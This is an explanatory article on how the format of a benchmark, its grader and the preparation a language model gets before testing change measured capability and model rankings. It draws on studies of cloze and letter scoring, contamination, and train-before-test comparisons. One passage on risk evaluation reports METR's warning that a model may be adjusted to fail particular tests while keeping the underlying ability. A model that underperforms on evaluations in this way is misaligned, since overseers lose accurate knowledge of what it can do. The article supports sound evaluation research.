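# Adapting language models to a task before testing them: how it changes measured capability and comparisons between models

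## What a benchmark score measures and what it means to prepare a model first

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks with known answers. The score is usually the share of items a model gets right. It can depend on the format of the questions as well as on ability, though most readers take it as a measure of ability. If a model's training included few questions in that format, the format alone can make it fail questions it could otherwise answer. Some researchers therefore give every model the same short training on the task before testing it. Whether this makes a comparison fairer depends on what the score is meant to measure and on why some models were better prepared than others.

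### Training and prompting

Pretraining comes first and usually takes most of the computing power. Developers run a very large amount of text through the model, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. After a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since web pages contain both.

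Developers train a base model further to make it more like an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it on example questions paired with target answers, which adjusts its weights to make similar answers more likely. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has undergone SFT on a wide range of requests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a checker instead of example answers to imitate. For a mathematics problem, for example, the model generates several attempts, a program compares each final result with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more probable.

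Either method can teach a model something new, and can also accustom it to a particular form of question and answer. Wang and Heckel (2026) argue in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that scores depend on this task familiarity as well as on ability, so direct evaluation (testing a model as released, with no task-specific training) can understate what a base model can do.

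A prompt is the text a tester gives a model. Much of the vocabulary for prompts comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds a worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds several, typically 10 to 100 in GPT-3's case. None of these prompts changes the model's weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. Examples can help just by showing what sort of answer the tester wants. Brown and colleagues conceded that zero-shot testing is sometimes "unfairly hard", because even a person may be unable to guess the expected format from an instruction alone.

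### One question, two ways of scoring it

ARC-Easy, a benchmark of grade-school science questions, includes one about which material makes up most of the Earth's core, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running such tests, uses this question to show the two common ways of scoring.

In the multiple-choice form, the prompt lists the four options beside the letters A to D and ends with "Answer:". The tester counts the letter to which the model gives the highest probability as its choice. Here the correct letter is B, for iron. In the cloze form, the prompt contains the question and "Answer:" but no options. The tester puts each option after "Answer:" in turn, computes the probability the model gives to that text, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer.

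Cloze scoring needs a correction for length. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers tend to lose to short ones. A common remedy divides the logarithm of the probability by the length of the answer:

score(a) = ln P(a | question) ÷ number of characters in a

Suppose the correct answer to a question is "iron", and a model gives it a probability of 0.02 and gives "basalt" 0.006. Iron wins on raw probability. If each log probability is divided by the answer's length in characters, counting the leading space as Gu and colleagues do, iron scores −0.78 (five characters) and basalt scores −0.73 (seven), so basalt wins and the same model is marked wrong. For benchmarks whose answers contain unusual wording, such as "whirlpool bath" where most people would write "bathtub", the standard instead divides P(a | question) by the probability of the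 same answer after the bare word "Answer:", which cancels out how rare the phrase is in general. No correction works for a question with "none of the above" among its options, because that phrase is meaningless without the other options.

The choice of format can affect a score more than the choice of model. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) scored 22 models by letter and by cloze, without worked examples. On MMLU, a benchmark of questions from 57 academic and professional subjects, the models averaged 63.6% by letter and 40.1% by cloze. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the likeliest continuation of a short scene, they averaged 34.4% by letter and 70.8% by cloze. Guessing gives 25% on either benchmark. Adding up to ten worked examples to the prompt narrowed the differences but often did not close them. A cloze prompt also leaves out information that some MMLU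 questions need ("Which of the following..."), so unfamiliarity with the format is not the whole explanation.

Following one model through its training gives cleaner evidence that answering by letter is a separate skill. Gu and colleagues tested a version of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on MMLU questions in both forms as it trained. Its letter score stayed at chance until it had processed about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was already well above chance. The model therefore had some of the knowledge before it could express it as a letter. The letter score later rose above the cloze score.

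This problem also affects published comparisons. On ARC-Challenge, the harder companion to ARC-Easy, a public leaderboard that used cloze scoring had Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B nearly tied, at 59.4% and 60.2%. Meta used letters and reported 67.6% and 78.6% in its Llama 3 documentation. Both sources put 25 examples in the prompt. Gu and colleagues recommend scoring every model in both forms and keeping the better result. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on a later generation of OLMo models, follows this rule.

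### Three things that go by the name of capability

People use the word "capability" to mean three things. The first is what a model does as released, in whatever set-up the tester chose. The second is what the same weights can do with better prompts, with tools such as a calculator or a web browser, or with more attempts. The third is what the model can do after further training on the task, which *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) calls model potential. A measurement of model potential means little unless the tester also states the amount of training, because enough examples can teach the model an ability it didn't have before.

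Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show an ability it already has, whether by prompting, tools or training. The elicitation gap is the score a model reaches after sufficient elicitation minus the score it gets in the test at hand. Gu and colleagues measured Llama3-70B on ARC-Challenge at 69.0% in the cloze format and 93.7% when it answered by letter, so a tester who used only cloze would have left a gap of at least 24.7 points. In practice every estimate of the gap is a lower bound, because nobody can show that the better set-up was the best one available.

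*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI performance, concludes that a capability claim is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it doesn't describe the elicitation behind it. It reports that papers on capabilities typically omit this description.

Training is hard to classify as elicitation because it can reveal an ability or create one. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that it mostly reveals abilities. The researchers froze 18 models and trained only one vector per layer, which was added to the model's internal state regardless of the question. Average accuracy on 17 tasks rose from 0.620 to 0.746, about the same as the 0.745 achieved with LoRA, a standard low-cost form of fine-tuning. Because the vector is the same for every input, it cannot work out individual answers, so the frozen model must be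 doing that part. This supports the paper's argument but does not settle it. The same kind of vector also did as well as LoRA when trained on an arbitrary lookup table, which no model could have known in advance, so a constant vector can evidently add new information too.

Which of these capabilities matters depends on the decision being made. A company deploying a model unmodified needs the released model's score, measured in a set-up close to the one its customers will use. If the product will add tools and carefully tuned prompts, the test should include them.

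Ordinary benchmark scores can be a poor guide to how well a model will perform after further training, so a model with a low score may be the better one to adapt. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports only a weak correlation between base models' results on benchmarks such as MMLU and their performance on open-ended tasks after further training.

A risk assessment needs to estimate what anyone could plausibly get the model to do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the score that models will achieve. METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, recommends in its 2024 guidelines that testers estimate the performance accessible with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". A thief who stole the weights could fine-tune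 them, and users of a widely deployed model will try far more prompts than any tester. METR also cautions that a developer may have adjusted a model to fail the particular tests while leaving most of the underlying ability intact. It described its recommendations as informed guesses, and at the time had not yet used them to run a full evaluation.

### From shared training sets to private ones

Researchers were already preparing models before comparing them in the 2010s, when language models needed training on a benchmark's task before they could attempt it. Each benchmark came with a training set and a test set, and researchers trained every model on the same training set. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes the resulting fine-tuned models as only a means of comparing their base models.

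This practice ended with GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues tested without fine-tuning. Its few-shot score on TriviaQA still matched or beat those of the best fine-tuned systems that also answered without looking anything up. Brown and colleagues objected that fine-tuning needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task, whereas a person manages with a sentence of instruction or a couple of demonstrations. They also objected that a large model trained on narrow data could learn accidental patterns in it, so that its benchmark score would exaggerate its grasp of the task.

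That last complaint still applies to anyone who trains models before testing them. The others concern fine-tuning as a way to build useful systems and don't apply to its use in comparing models on equal terms. Few-shot prompting became dominant anyway, probably because it was much simpler. Some researchers objected, including Bommasani and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that evaluations should account for the resources used to adapt each model.

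Giving every model the same few-shot examples is closer to equal treatment when the models have had similar training. Over the following years their training became less similar, and a few examples in a prompt could not even out such large differences. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, developers' technical reports began to mention practices that bring pretraining closer to the tests from late 2023. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo mixed instruction data into pretraining, while those of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixture of training text by comparing how alternatives performed on benchmarks.

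Outsiders also cannot easily find out how large the differences are. *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a paper urging developers to report how much their training data overlaps with test data, found that most models had no public figures on this overlap. Third parties could not measure it directly because they had no access to the training data.

### Training on the test task is not contamination

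Two things can give a model an advantage on a benchmark. Training on the test task means using knowledge of the evaluation task during training, without training on the test items themselves. For example, Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining data to look more like question answering. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. GPT-3 was at risk of contamination because its training text included Common Crawl, a large scrape of the public web, where some benchmarks were available. Brown and colleagues searched for overlap between the benchmarks and the training data and judged its effect minimal on most datasets. For the few where it might have inflated the result, they withheld the score or marked it with an asterisk.

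Researchers agree that training data should not include test items. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and athletes generally took it up. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues similarly propose fine-tuning every language model on the same task data before the test.

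The two problems also call for different remedies. A developer can remove contamination by deleting test items from the training data, but the model will keep any practice it has had with the format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that the format can matter by itself. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in cloze form, newer models had no significant advantage over older ones of equal pretraining compute. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, a large advantage appeared. If the newer models had simply memorised the answers, they would probably have had some advantage in the cloze form too.

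*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) extends the word "contamination" to training examples of a task that appear in a model's pretraining data, which the definitions above call training on the test task. Li and Flanigan found that models were more likely to beat a trivial baseline (always giving the most common label) on datasets published before the models' training data was collected than on datasets published afterwards. Either training on the test task or exposure to the test items themselves could explain this pattern, since an older dataset's training examples and test items may have been put online together.

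Li and Flanigan's search of the fine-tuning data for two open models is more direct, but noisy. The data for Alpaca, a model built on Meta's LLaMA, contained eight examples of SST-2, a sentiment-labelling task, and Alpaca outscored LLaMA on that task by 14.6%. But Alpaca also outscored LLaMA by 24.2% on CREPE, a task for which they found no examples.

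## Finding out whether an unfamiliar format is lowering the score

When a model does badly on a benchmark, the tester needs to know whether it lacks the ability or has trouble with the format of the task. The tester can often find out by reading the model's outputs, which takes far less work than training every model before the test. Sometimes the cause is a fault in the test itself, which the tester can fix without any training.

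### How a format hides ability

Sometimes the answer is right but the grader cannot read it. For many benchmarks, the grader is a short program that searches the output for a letter or number and marks the item wrong if it finds none. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, tested four models on questions from seven benchmarks, using five sets of layout instructions. One set asked for a bare JSON object, a structured format that programs can read. Microsoft's Phi-4 began 85.3% of its replies with a code fence, a line of backticks used to mark off code. The grader could parse only 2.8% of these replies, and the model scored 0.7%. Averaged over the benchmarks, Phi-4's accuracy differed by 76 points between its best and worst layouts, compared with 2 points for Qwen-2.5-72B. The measured gap between the two models therefore depends heavily on the layout the tester chooses.

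The chat template can also affect the score. Developers train chat models on text in which special markers separate the user's turns from the model's, and the template is the arrangement of those markers. Testers may mistakenly leave it out, use another model's, or apply one to a base model. Typical signs of these mistakes are outputs that continue the question, invent a further user turn or never stop. Even a model's own template can lower its score, so it is worth testing the model both with and without it. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that, in a test of six models on 200 mathematics questions, applying each model's own template lowered accuracy for all six.

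Some models favour one option letter whatever the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that small models are especially prone to choosing A. A lopsided count of answers is a sign of this bias, and moving the correct option through every position confirms it. Worked examples can also push a model towards one letter, so Gu and colleagues balance the correct letters across their five examples. The space before the letter can affect the score too, because most models treat "B" and "B" with a space before it as different tokens. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.5% on MMLU when the scored token was the bare letter and 63.9% when it included the space.

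A prompt that leads the model to answer at once, without any working, can hide its ability on questions that need several steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that three examples with written-out reasoning raised the accuracy of the base version of Gemma-2-9B by 20 to 54 points. The examples showed both a format and a method, so the gain could have come from either. At most 22% of the model's outputs followed the numbered-step layout the researchers wanted, so a check on layout alone would have missed most of the improvement.

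Finally, a limit on output length can cut off an answer in mid-sentence, or cut off the reasoning before the model gives an answer. Mehta's limit was 24 tokens, even for the layout that asked for reasoning first, so truncation may account for some of the unparseable replies in that study. Truncation may also explain an odd result in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026), an audit of small models that allowed 32 tokens for an ordinary answer. The accuracy of one model, a DeepSeek model trained to reason at length, varied by 91.6 points between prompts on the sentiment task SST-2, far more than any other model's. The paper does not test this explanation.

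### A diagnostic routine

A tester with a suspiciously low score can run five checks, none of which involves training.

1. Read a few dozen of the wrong answers in full. This is only possible if the tester saved complete outputs, which also allows anyone to rescore them later with a different grader.
2. Count the answers the grader could not parse, separately for each model and prompt. If a model scores 40% and another 30% of its outputs are unparseable, a perfect grader could put it anywhere from 40% to 70%.
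3. Compare the score with chance. Guessing gets about 25% on four-option questions, so a score far below that usually means the grader is throwing away correct answers. A score close to 25% is harder to interpret, because a model that always picks A gets it too.
4. Change the wording, the template, the number of examples and the length limit, one at a time, and keep the questions the same.
5. Score multiple-choice questions both by letter and in cloze form. If the cloze score is well above chance and the letter score is not, the model has knowledge it cannot yet express as a letter.

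Karmakar and Chatterjee found a fault of this kind in their own work. Five instruction-tuned models averaged 79.6% on ARC-Challenge with four ordinary prompts. A fifth prompt asked them to think step by step and put the letter on the last line, and the average fell to 14.2%. That is well below chance, so a loss of ability could not fully explain the drop. The grader accepted an answer only if the output, or its last line, began with the correct letter, but the models tended to put the letter inside a sentence.

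The researchers then regraded the same outputs by searching for phrases such as "the correct answer is", which brought the average back to 75.5%. Separately, they added a request for the final answer to the end of each output and forced the model to produce one of the four letters. This gave an average of 80.8%, so the step-by-step prompt had not lowered the average score. The two methods gave substantially different scores only for Qwen-2.5-7B, which scored 71.0% with the phrase search and 89.6% with the added request. Some of its outputs repeated themselves up to the 256-token limit, which caused errors in the phrase search.

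Changing the format can also rule it out as the cause of a low score. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a DeepSeek reasoning model did worse than its published scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The researchers tried three prompts on 100 of the questions, including the format its developer recommends, and the model scored between 38% and 44% with each. A sample of 100 is too small to detect minor effects, but the prompt was clearly not lowering the score by tens of points. The researchers suspect their decoding method, because they always took the most probable next token, whereas the published scores came from random sampling. This test did not vary the decoding, so it cannot confirm that explanation.

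### Changing the format and keeping the questions

A format that handicaps every model equally lowers their scores but needn't change their order. Comparisons are more seriously affected when some models have had more training on the format than others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models for this by estimating how much models from after November 2023 outscored earlier ones at equal pretraining compute. They asked the same questions in both formats, then repeated the multiple-choice test after fine-tuning every model on multiple-choice training questions. The table gives the newer models' advantage in percentage points.

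| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

Newer models gained an advantage on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally use cloze scoring, when the options were listed with letters. Switching MMLU from its usual lettered options to cloze scoring nearly removed their advantage on that benchmark, which many readers would have taken for greater knowledge.

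Memorised test items are a poor explanation for this pattern, since they should have helped in cloze form too. The newer models may have memorised the items in lettered form, including the correct letter, which might not help with cloze, but then fine-tuning should not have closed the gap. The fine-tuning data came from training sets, so it could give the older models practice with lettered options but not the answers to the test.

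The MMLU result is a little less certain because cloze scores on MMLU are closer to chance, which shrinks any difference between models. That probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 6.8 points to 0.8. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that standard MMLU measures a mix of knowledge and skill at answering multiple-choice questions. They recommend cloze scoring for knowledge benchmarks when researchers want smooth, predictable trends among smaller models.

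### Task demands, small models and people

Developmental psychologists have long faced the same problem. A child who has an ability can still fail a test of it because the test also requires memory, attention or an understanding of the question. Psychologists call these extra requirements task demands. Infants of six to nine months, for example, look towards an object when someone names it but cannot yet say the word, so a test that required speech would not detect that they understand it.

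Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish task demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, whereas turning its sums into word problems adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic. To find out whether such demands hurt weak models more than strong ones, they tested 13 open base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

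They used two pairs of methods. In the first pair, the model either had to write the answer to a puzzle or only had to give the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the task is to find the price of the coat. The answer is $1.50, though $3 comes to mind first. In the second pair, the researchers either asked the model a question about language, such as which of two sentences is more grammatical, or read off the probability it gave to each sentence.

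For tasks with right and wrong answers, they measured the difference in log odds:

demand gap = ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is accuracy with the less demanding method and p₂ is accuracy with the more demanding one. A model that scores 80% and 60% has a gap of about 0.98. The gap generally shrank as models grew, and the effect was statistically significant in three of the four areas tested. The exception was the trick puzzles, where larger models tended to give the intuitive wrong answer. The gap also changed little with size in the Pythia family on several tasks. Hu and Frank then tested OLMo 7B on two of the tasks at different points in its training, and the less demanding method revealed the ability earlier on both.

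A demanding format can therefore exaggerate a large model's advantage over a small one from the same family. Across families, size is a much less reliable predictor of sensitivity to format. Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable relation between size and sensitivity to the prompt in ten instruction-tuned models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters. However, the range of sizes was narrow, and the models came from seven families with different training, which could easily hide an effect of size.

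Comparisons between models and people raise the same difficulty. Participants in an experiment usually receive instructions, and often some practice, before the scored questions. A model tested zero-shot receives no practice, so part of any human lead may come from the preparation. Hu and Frank point to work by Firestone (2020) and Lampinen (2023) on "species-fair" comparisons, which try to test both under comparable conditions. A few worked examples in the prompt are the nearest equivalent to practice trials. Thousands of training examples would give the model far more preparation than human participants get and bias the comparison in its favor.

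### How much prompt sensitivity comes from the grader

Small changes to a prompt can change scores a lot, and two papers from autumn 2025 disagree about why. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters, including the line break, the comma and the hash sign. On MMLU, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each scored 18 to 29 points lower with their worst separator than with their best. GPT-4o ranged from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an at sign. The researchers could make any model in their ranking come first by choosing the separator. Telling the model in the prompt which character separated the examples raised average scores.

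Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that most of this apparent sensitivity comes from rigid grading. They gave seven models 12 paraphrased prompt templates and scored the answers in two ways. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional method compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options. In the other method, a second language model judged whether the written answer matched the correct one. Under the conventional method, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The rankings of the four open models also became more consistent across templates, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

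The conventional grader for MATH, a set of competition problems, already simplified expressions and recognised equivalent ones. Its rankings were about as stable as the judge's, which suggests that a carefully written program can also produce stable rankings. Human annotators mostly agreed with the judge's verdicts.

However, Hua and colleagues changed more than the grader on the multiple-choice benchmarks. The conventional method scored the probabilities of the options, so the model never wrote an answer. Their result shows that these probabilities are sensitive to the template, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rigid matching. Their human check also found that individual answers still changed with the template, although the changes largely cancelled out in the average. Only 52% of the sampled questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, got the same verdict under all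 12 templates, compared with 73% across all six benchmarks.

The separator study has a different weakness. In its set-up, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never scored above 47.7% on ARC-Challenge with any separator, but the same model averaged about 83% in Hua and colleagues' test with a judge. Su and colleagues say they were not trying to get the best score from any model, and they used a popular evaluation program, so their warning applies to leaderboards that test in the same way. But their result is weak evidence of how sensitive the model is to the separator when it is tested well, because their set-up missed about 35 points of its ability.

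The grader probably accounts for many of the largest swings in average scores. Mehta's results support this, since the share of parseable replies correlated closely with accuracy (0.825) across combinations of model, task and layout. Other effects remain unexplained. When Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction away from the sentence to be classified, accuracy fell by 6 to 47 points in all ten of their tests on news topics and sentiment, but changed little on ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro. They suggest that a lone sentence may look like text to continue instead of text to classify, but they did not test this.

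### Reliable, brittle and absent questions

A model's average score can stay steady while the questions it answers correctly change. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote each benchmark question in several ways and measured the share of wordings a model answered correctly, which they call the question's accessibility. A question is reliable if the model succeeds on every wording, absent if it fails on every one, and brittle if the results are mixed. A model's accessibility profile is the distribution of these shares across a whole benchmark.

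GPT-4.1-mini reworded the questions, and two other models checked that the meaning stayed the same. Human annotators agreed with that check on about 97% of the pairs they examined. Each question had at least five wordings, with a median of 7 to 10 depending on the benchmark. The researchers tested 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks. For the median model, 55% of questions were brittle on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, 37% on MMLU, and between 20% and 24% on two mathematics benchmarks and a test of tool use. Only 6% were brittle on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, because most models failed most of them in every wording.

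A brittle question is some evidence that the model has an ability it shows only part of the time, but on multiple-choice tests it could also reflect luck. A model that guessed afresh on each of eight wordings of a four-option question would get at least one right 90% of the time. The absent label can also be wrong. The researchers varied the wording of the question but kept the system instructions and grading fixed, so a question the model can answer would be labeled absent if the format blocked every answer.

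Random variation in the model's output does not account for most of the effect. A smaller experiment with four models and three benchmarks compared pairs of answers to the same wording with pairs of answers to different wordings, using the same sampling settings. Answers to different wordings disagreed more in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, one of Qwen-3 8B's two answers was right and the other wrong 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed.

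The profile also affects which of two models looks better. If a question's accessibility is A, the chance of succeeding on at least one of k random wordings is 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ, and the chance of succeeding on all of them is Aᵏ. Faghih and colleagues call the benchmark averages of these chances Access@k and Reliable@k. Suppose one model answers half the questions under every wording and the rest under none, while a second answers every question under half its wordings. Both have a mean accessibility of 50%. With five wordings, the first model scores 50% on both measures, while the second scores about 97% on Access@5 and 3% on Reliable@5.

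Real models differ less than that, but reversals are common. Among 118 pairs of models whose mean accessibility was within 2 points, the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders for 53%. On MMLU, Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B were within 0.1 points on average, but Llama-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead when all five wordings had to succeed and 9.3 points behind when one was enough. The newer model therefore better suits a user who can check answers and try again, while the older one better suits a user who needs the same result every time. Testing two wordings on half the questions takes as many runs as an ordinary test, and it estimated average performance about as precisely on five of the six benchmarks.

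### Facts a model can use in only some tasks

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found evidence that a model's knowledge itself partly depends on the task, so an unfamiliar format may do more than hide what the model already knows. They tested OLMo-3-7B at 105 checkpoints saved during its training, using 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France. They presented the facts in six forms, including open questions, filling in a blank, multiple choice and judging a statement true or false. They varied the wording and the position of the correct option so that neither could decide the result.

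If a model stored each fact in one shared place, a fact it could use in one format should also be available in every other format it had learned. This prediction failed in 47.9% of the cases the researchers could test, and in 50.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model. However, they counted a format as learned even if the model could reliably retrieve only a quarter of the facts in it, so some of the failures may come from half-learned formats rather than separate storage.

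A second experiment examined storage more directly. For each fact in each form, the researchers searched several models for a small set of internal components that the correct answer depended on, then switched them off. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, this cut accuracy on the targeted form by 29% to 89%, but changed accuracy on the same fact in other forms, and on other facts in the same form, by no more than 8%.

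Success in one form is thus limited evidence of success in another, and a correct multiple-choice answer is weaker evidence of usable knowledge than a correct written one. Facts that the model could already produce in its own words became available in a new form 40% to 90% of the time, excluding true-or-false judgements. For facts it could so far only recognise, by choosing an option or judging a statement, the range was 3% to 42%.

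When Elhelo and colleagues switched off the components for one form in Gemma-2-9B, reasoning before answering helped the model get around the missing connection. Its accuracy on facts about landmarks fell by 12–30% when it could reason first, compared with 20–72% when it had to answer directly. Testers should therefore let a model reason in writing before concluding that it lacks a fact. If a model shows knowledge in cloze form but not when answering with a letter, it may still have to learn to use many of those facts in the new form, even after it has learned how to pick a letter.

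## Working out how unequal preparation biases a comparison

When some models are better prepared for a test's format than others, we can work out the size of the error in comparing them from the definition of the elicitation gap.

### The bias formula

Let C be a model's elicited ability, which is the score it would reach after sufficient elicitation, and let u be its elicitation gap in the test at hand. The model's observed score S is then C − u, and the observed difference between two models A and B is

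S_A − S_B = (C_A − C_B) − (u_A − u_B)

The tester wants to know C_A − C_B, so the error in the comparison is the difference between the two gaps. If the format lowers both models' scores by 10 points, the gaps cancel and the comparison is correct.

Suppose model A has an elicited ability of 62 and a gap of 15, while model B has an elicited ability of 60 and a gap of 2. Their observed scores are 47 and 58, so model A is 2 points better but appears 11 points worse. The order reverses whenever the better model's gap exceeds the other's by more than the true difference in ability. Competing models are often only a few points apart, so a small difference in their gaps can be enough to reverse them.

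Two models that are equally unfamiliar with a test can still have different gaps between their elicited ability and their measured score. A model that cannot answer by letter scores about 25% on a four-option test however much it knows. If two such models have elicited abilities of 60% and 40%, their gaps are about 35 and 15 points, and both get about the same score.

Training both models on the task should shrink both gaps, but it may also add ability. If d is the ability a model gains and v is the gap that remains, the difference after training is

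S′_A − S′_B = (C_A − C_B) + (d_A − d_B) − (v_A − v_B)

This equals the original difference in ability if the training teaches both models the same amount and leaves them with the same gap. A tester cannot observe d or v directly, so evidence that the method works must be indirect.

### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the bias across 56 open base models that date from 2021 to mid-2024 and have 70 million to 70 billion parameters. A public leaderboard listed all of them as pretrained only, and their technical reports mention no fine-tuning.

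The researchers wanted to compare models pretrained with the same amount of compute. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so they estimated compute as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. By this estimate, Pythia 6.9B took about 1.2 × 10²² operations to train on 300 billion tokens, and Llama 2 70B took about 8.4 × 10²³ to train on 2 trillion.

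They then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α·max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

The letters C and N have new meanings here:

- A is the model's accuracy on the benchmark.
- C is its pretraining compute.
- c_e is the point on the log scale of compute at which scores begin to rise above chance. The max term keeps the predicted score flat until then.
- α is the rate at which accuracy rises with log compute after that point.
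- N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an earlier one.
- θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.
- r is the accuracy a model would get by guessing.

For the models as released, θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Both leads were statistically significant, even with models grouped by family to account for similarities within each family.

Next, they fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K they combined two collections of mathematics problems, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, with about 600,000 examples. Each model went through the data three times. Afterwards the difference between newer and older models was about half a point on each benchmark and no longer significant. The older models gained much more from the training, and many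 rose from chance level to at least ten points above it.

The exact cut-off date makes little difference. The researchers repeated the analysis with two other dates, then compared models trained on both English and Chinese text with models trained mainly on English, regardless of date. They also ran the analysis on 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. The table gives the difference between the two groups in percentage points.

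| Groups compared | MMLU, as released | MMLU, after common training | GSM8K, as released | GSM8K, after common training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, before and after November 2023 | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Base models, before and after September 2023 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 15.8 | 0.5 |
| Base models, before and after January 2024 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 14.6 | 0.9 |
| English and Chinese against mainly English | 9.2 | 0.9 | 12.5 | 1.1 |
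| Instruction-tuned and chat models, before and after November 2023 | 6.3 | 0.1 | 15.4 | 2.7 |

The language groups overlap considerably with the date groups, so the language row is only partly independent evidence. The last row is more surprising, because instruction tuning should already have taught older models to answer questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that developers in early and mid-2023 tuned chat models to please users and paid less attention to benchmarks than they did later.

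### Recreating the gap on purpose

Newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides how much they were trained for the task, so the researchers tested whether such training alone could produce a lead of this size. They fine-tuned copies of older models on the task data for one pass. At equal compute, the copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. The larger lead makes sense, because every copy had been trained for the task and some of the newer models may not have been.

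They then gave the originals and the copies the full common training. The difference fell to 0.6 points on both benchmarks and was not significant. In an earlier version of the experiment, from July 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues split the older models at random and fine-tuned one half. The fine-tuned half led by 9.2 and 19.4 points, and common training reduced those leads to 0.5 and 1.6. The later design is cleaner because it compares each model with a copy of itself, so the two groups cannot differ by chance.

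The experiment shows that practice can produce a lead as large as the one in the data, and that common training can remove a lead that comes from practice. No group of models in the experiment had a genuine advantage in ability, so it cannot show whether common training would have preserved such an advantage.

### Model families and the pace of progress

The bias can make one developer's models look much better than another's. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared three model families that probably had very different amounts of practice. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a set of curated text collections that probably contains little task data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on web text, which probably contains more. The developers of Qwen 1.5 deliberately added instruction data to pretraining.

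As released, Qwen 1.5 was the best of the three at any level of compute, and every Pythia model scored no better than chance. A developer with these results would have had no reason to build a larger Pythia. After all three families received the same training, they improved with compute at about the same rate, and none was clearly ahead. Across all 56 models, the training changed a model's MMLU rank by an average of 4.8 places and by as many as 16. Zhang and colleagues later used the same approach to study whether rankings agree across benchmarks.

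Common training also shrinks estimates of progress. The researchers drew a line through the best scores at each level of compute, first for the older models alone and then for all the models, and used the area between the two lines to measure improvement since November 2023. Common training cut this area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K.

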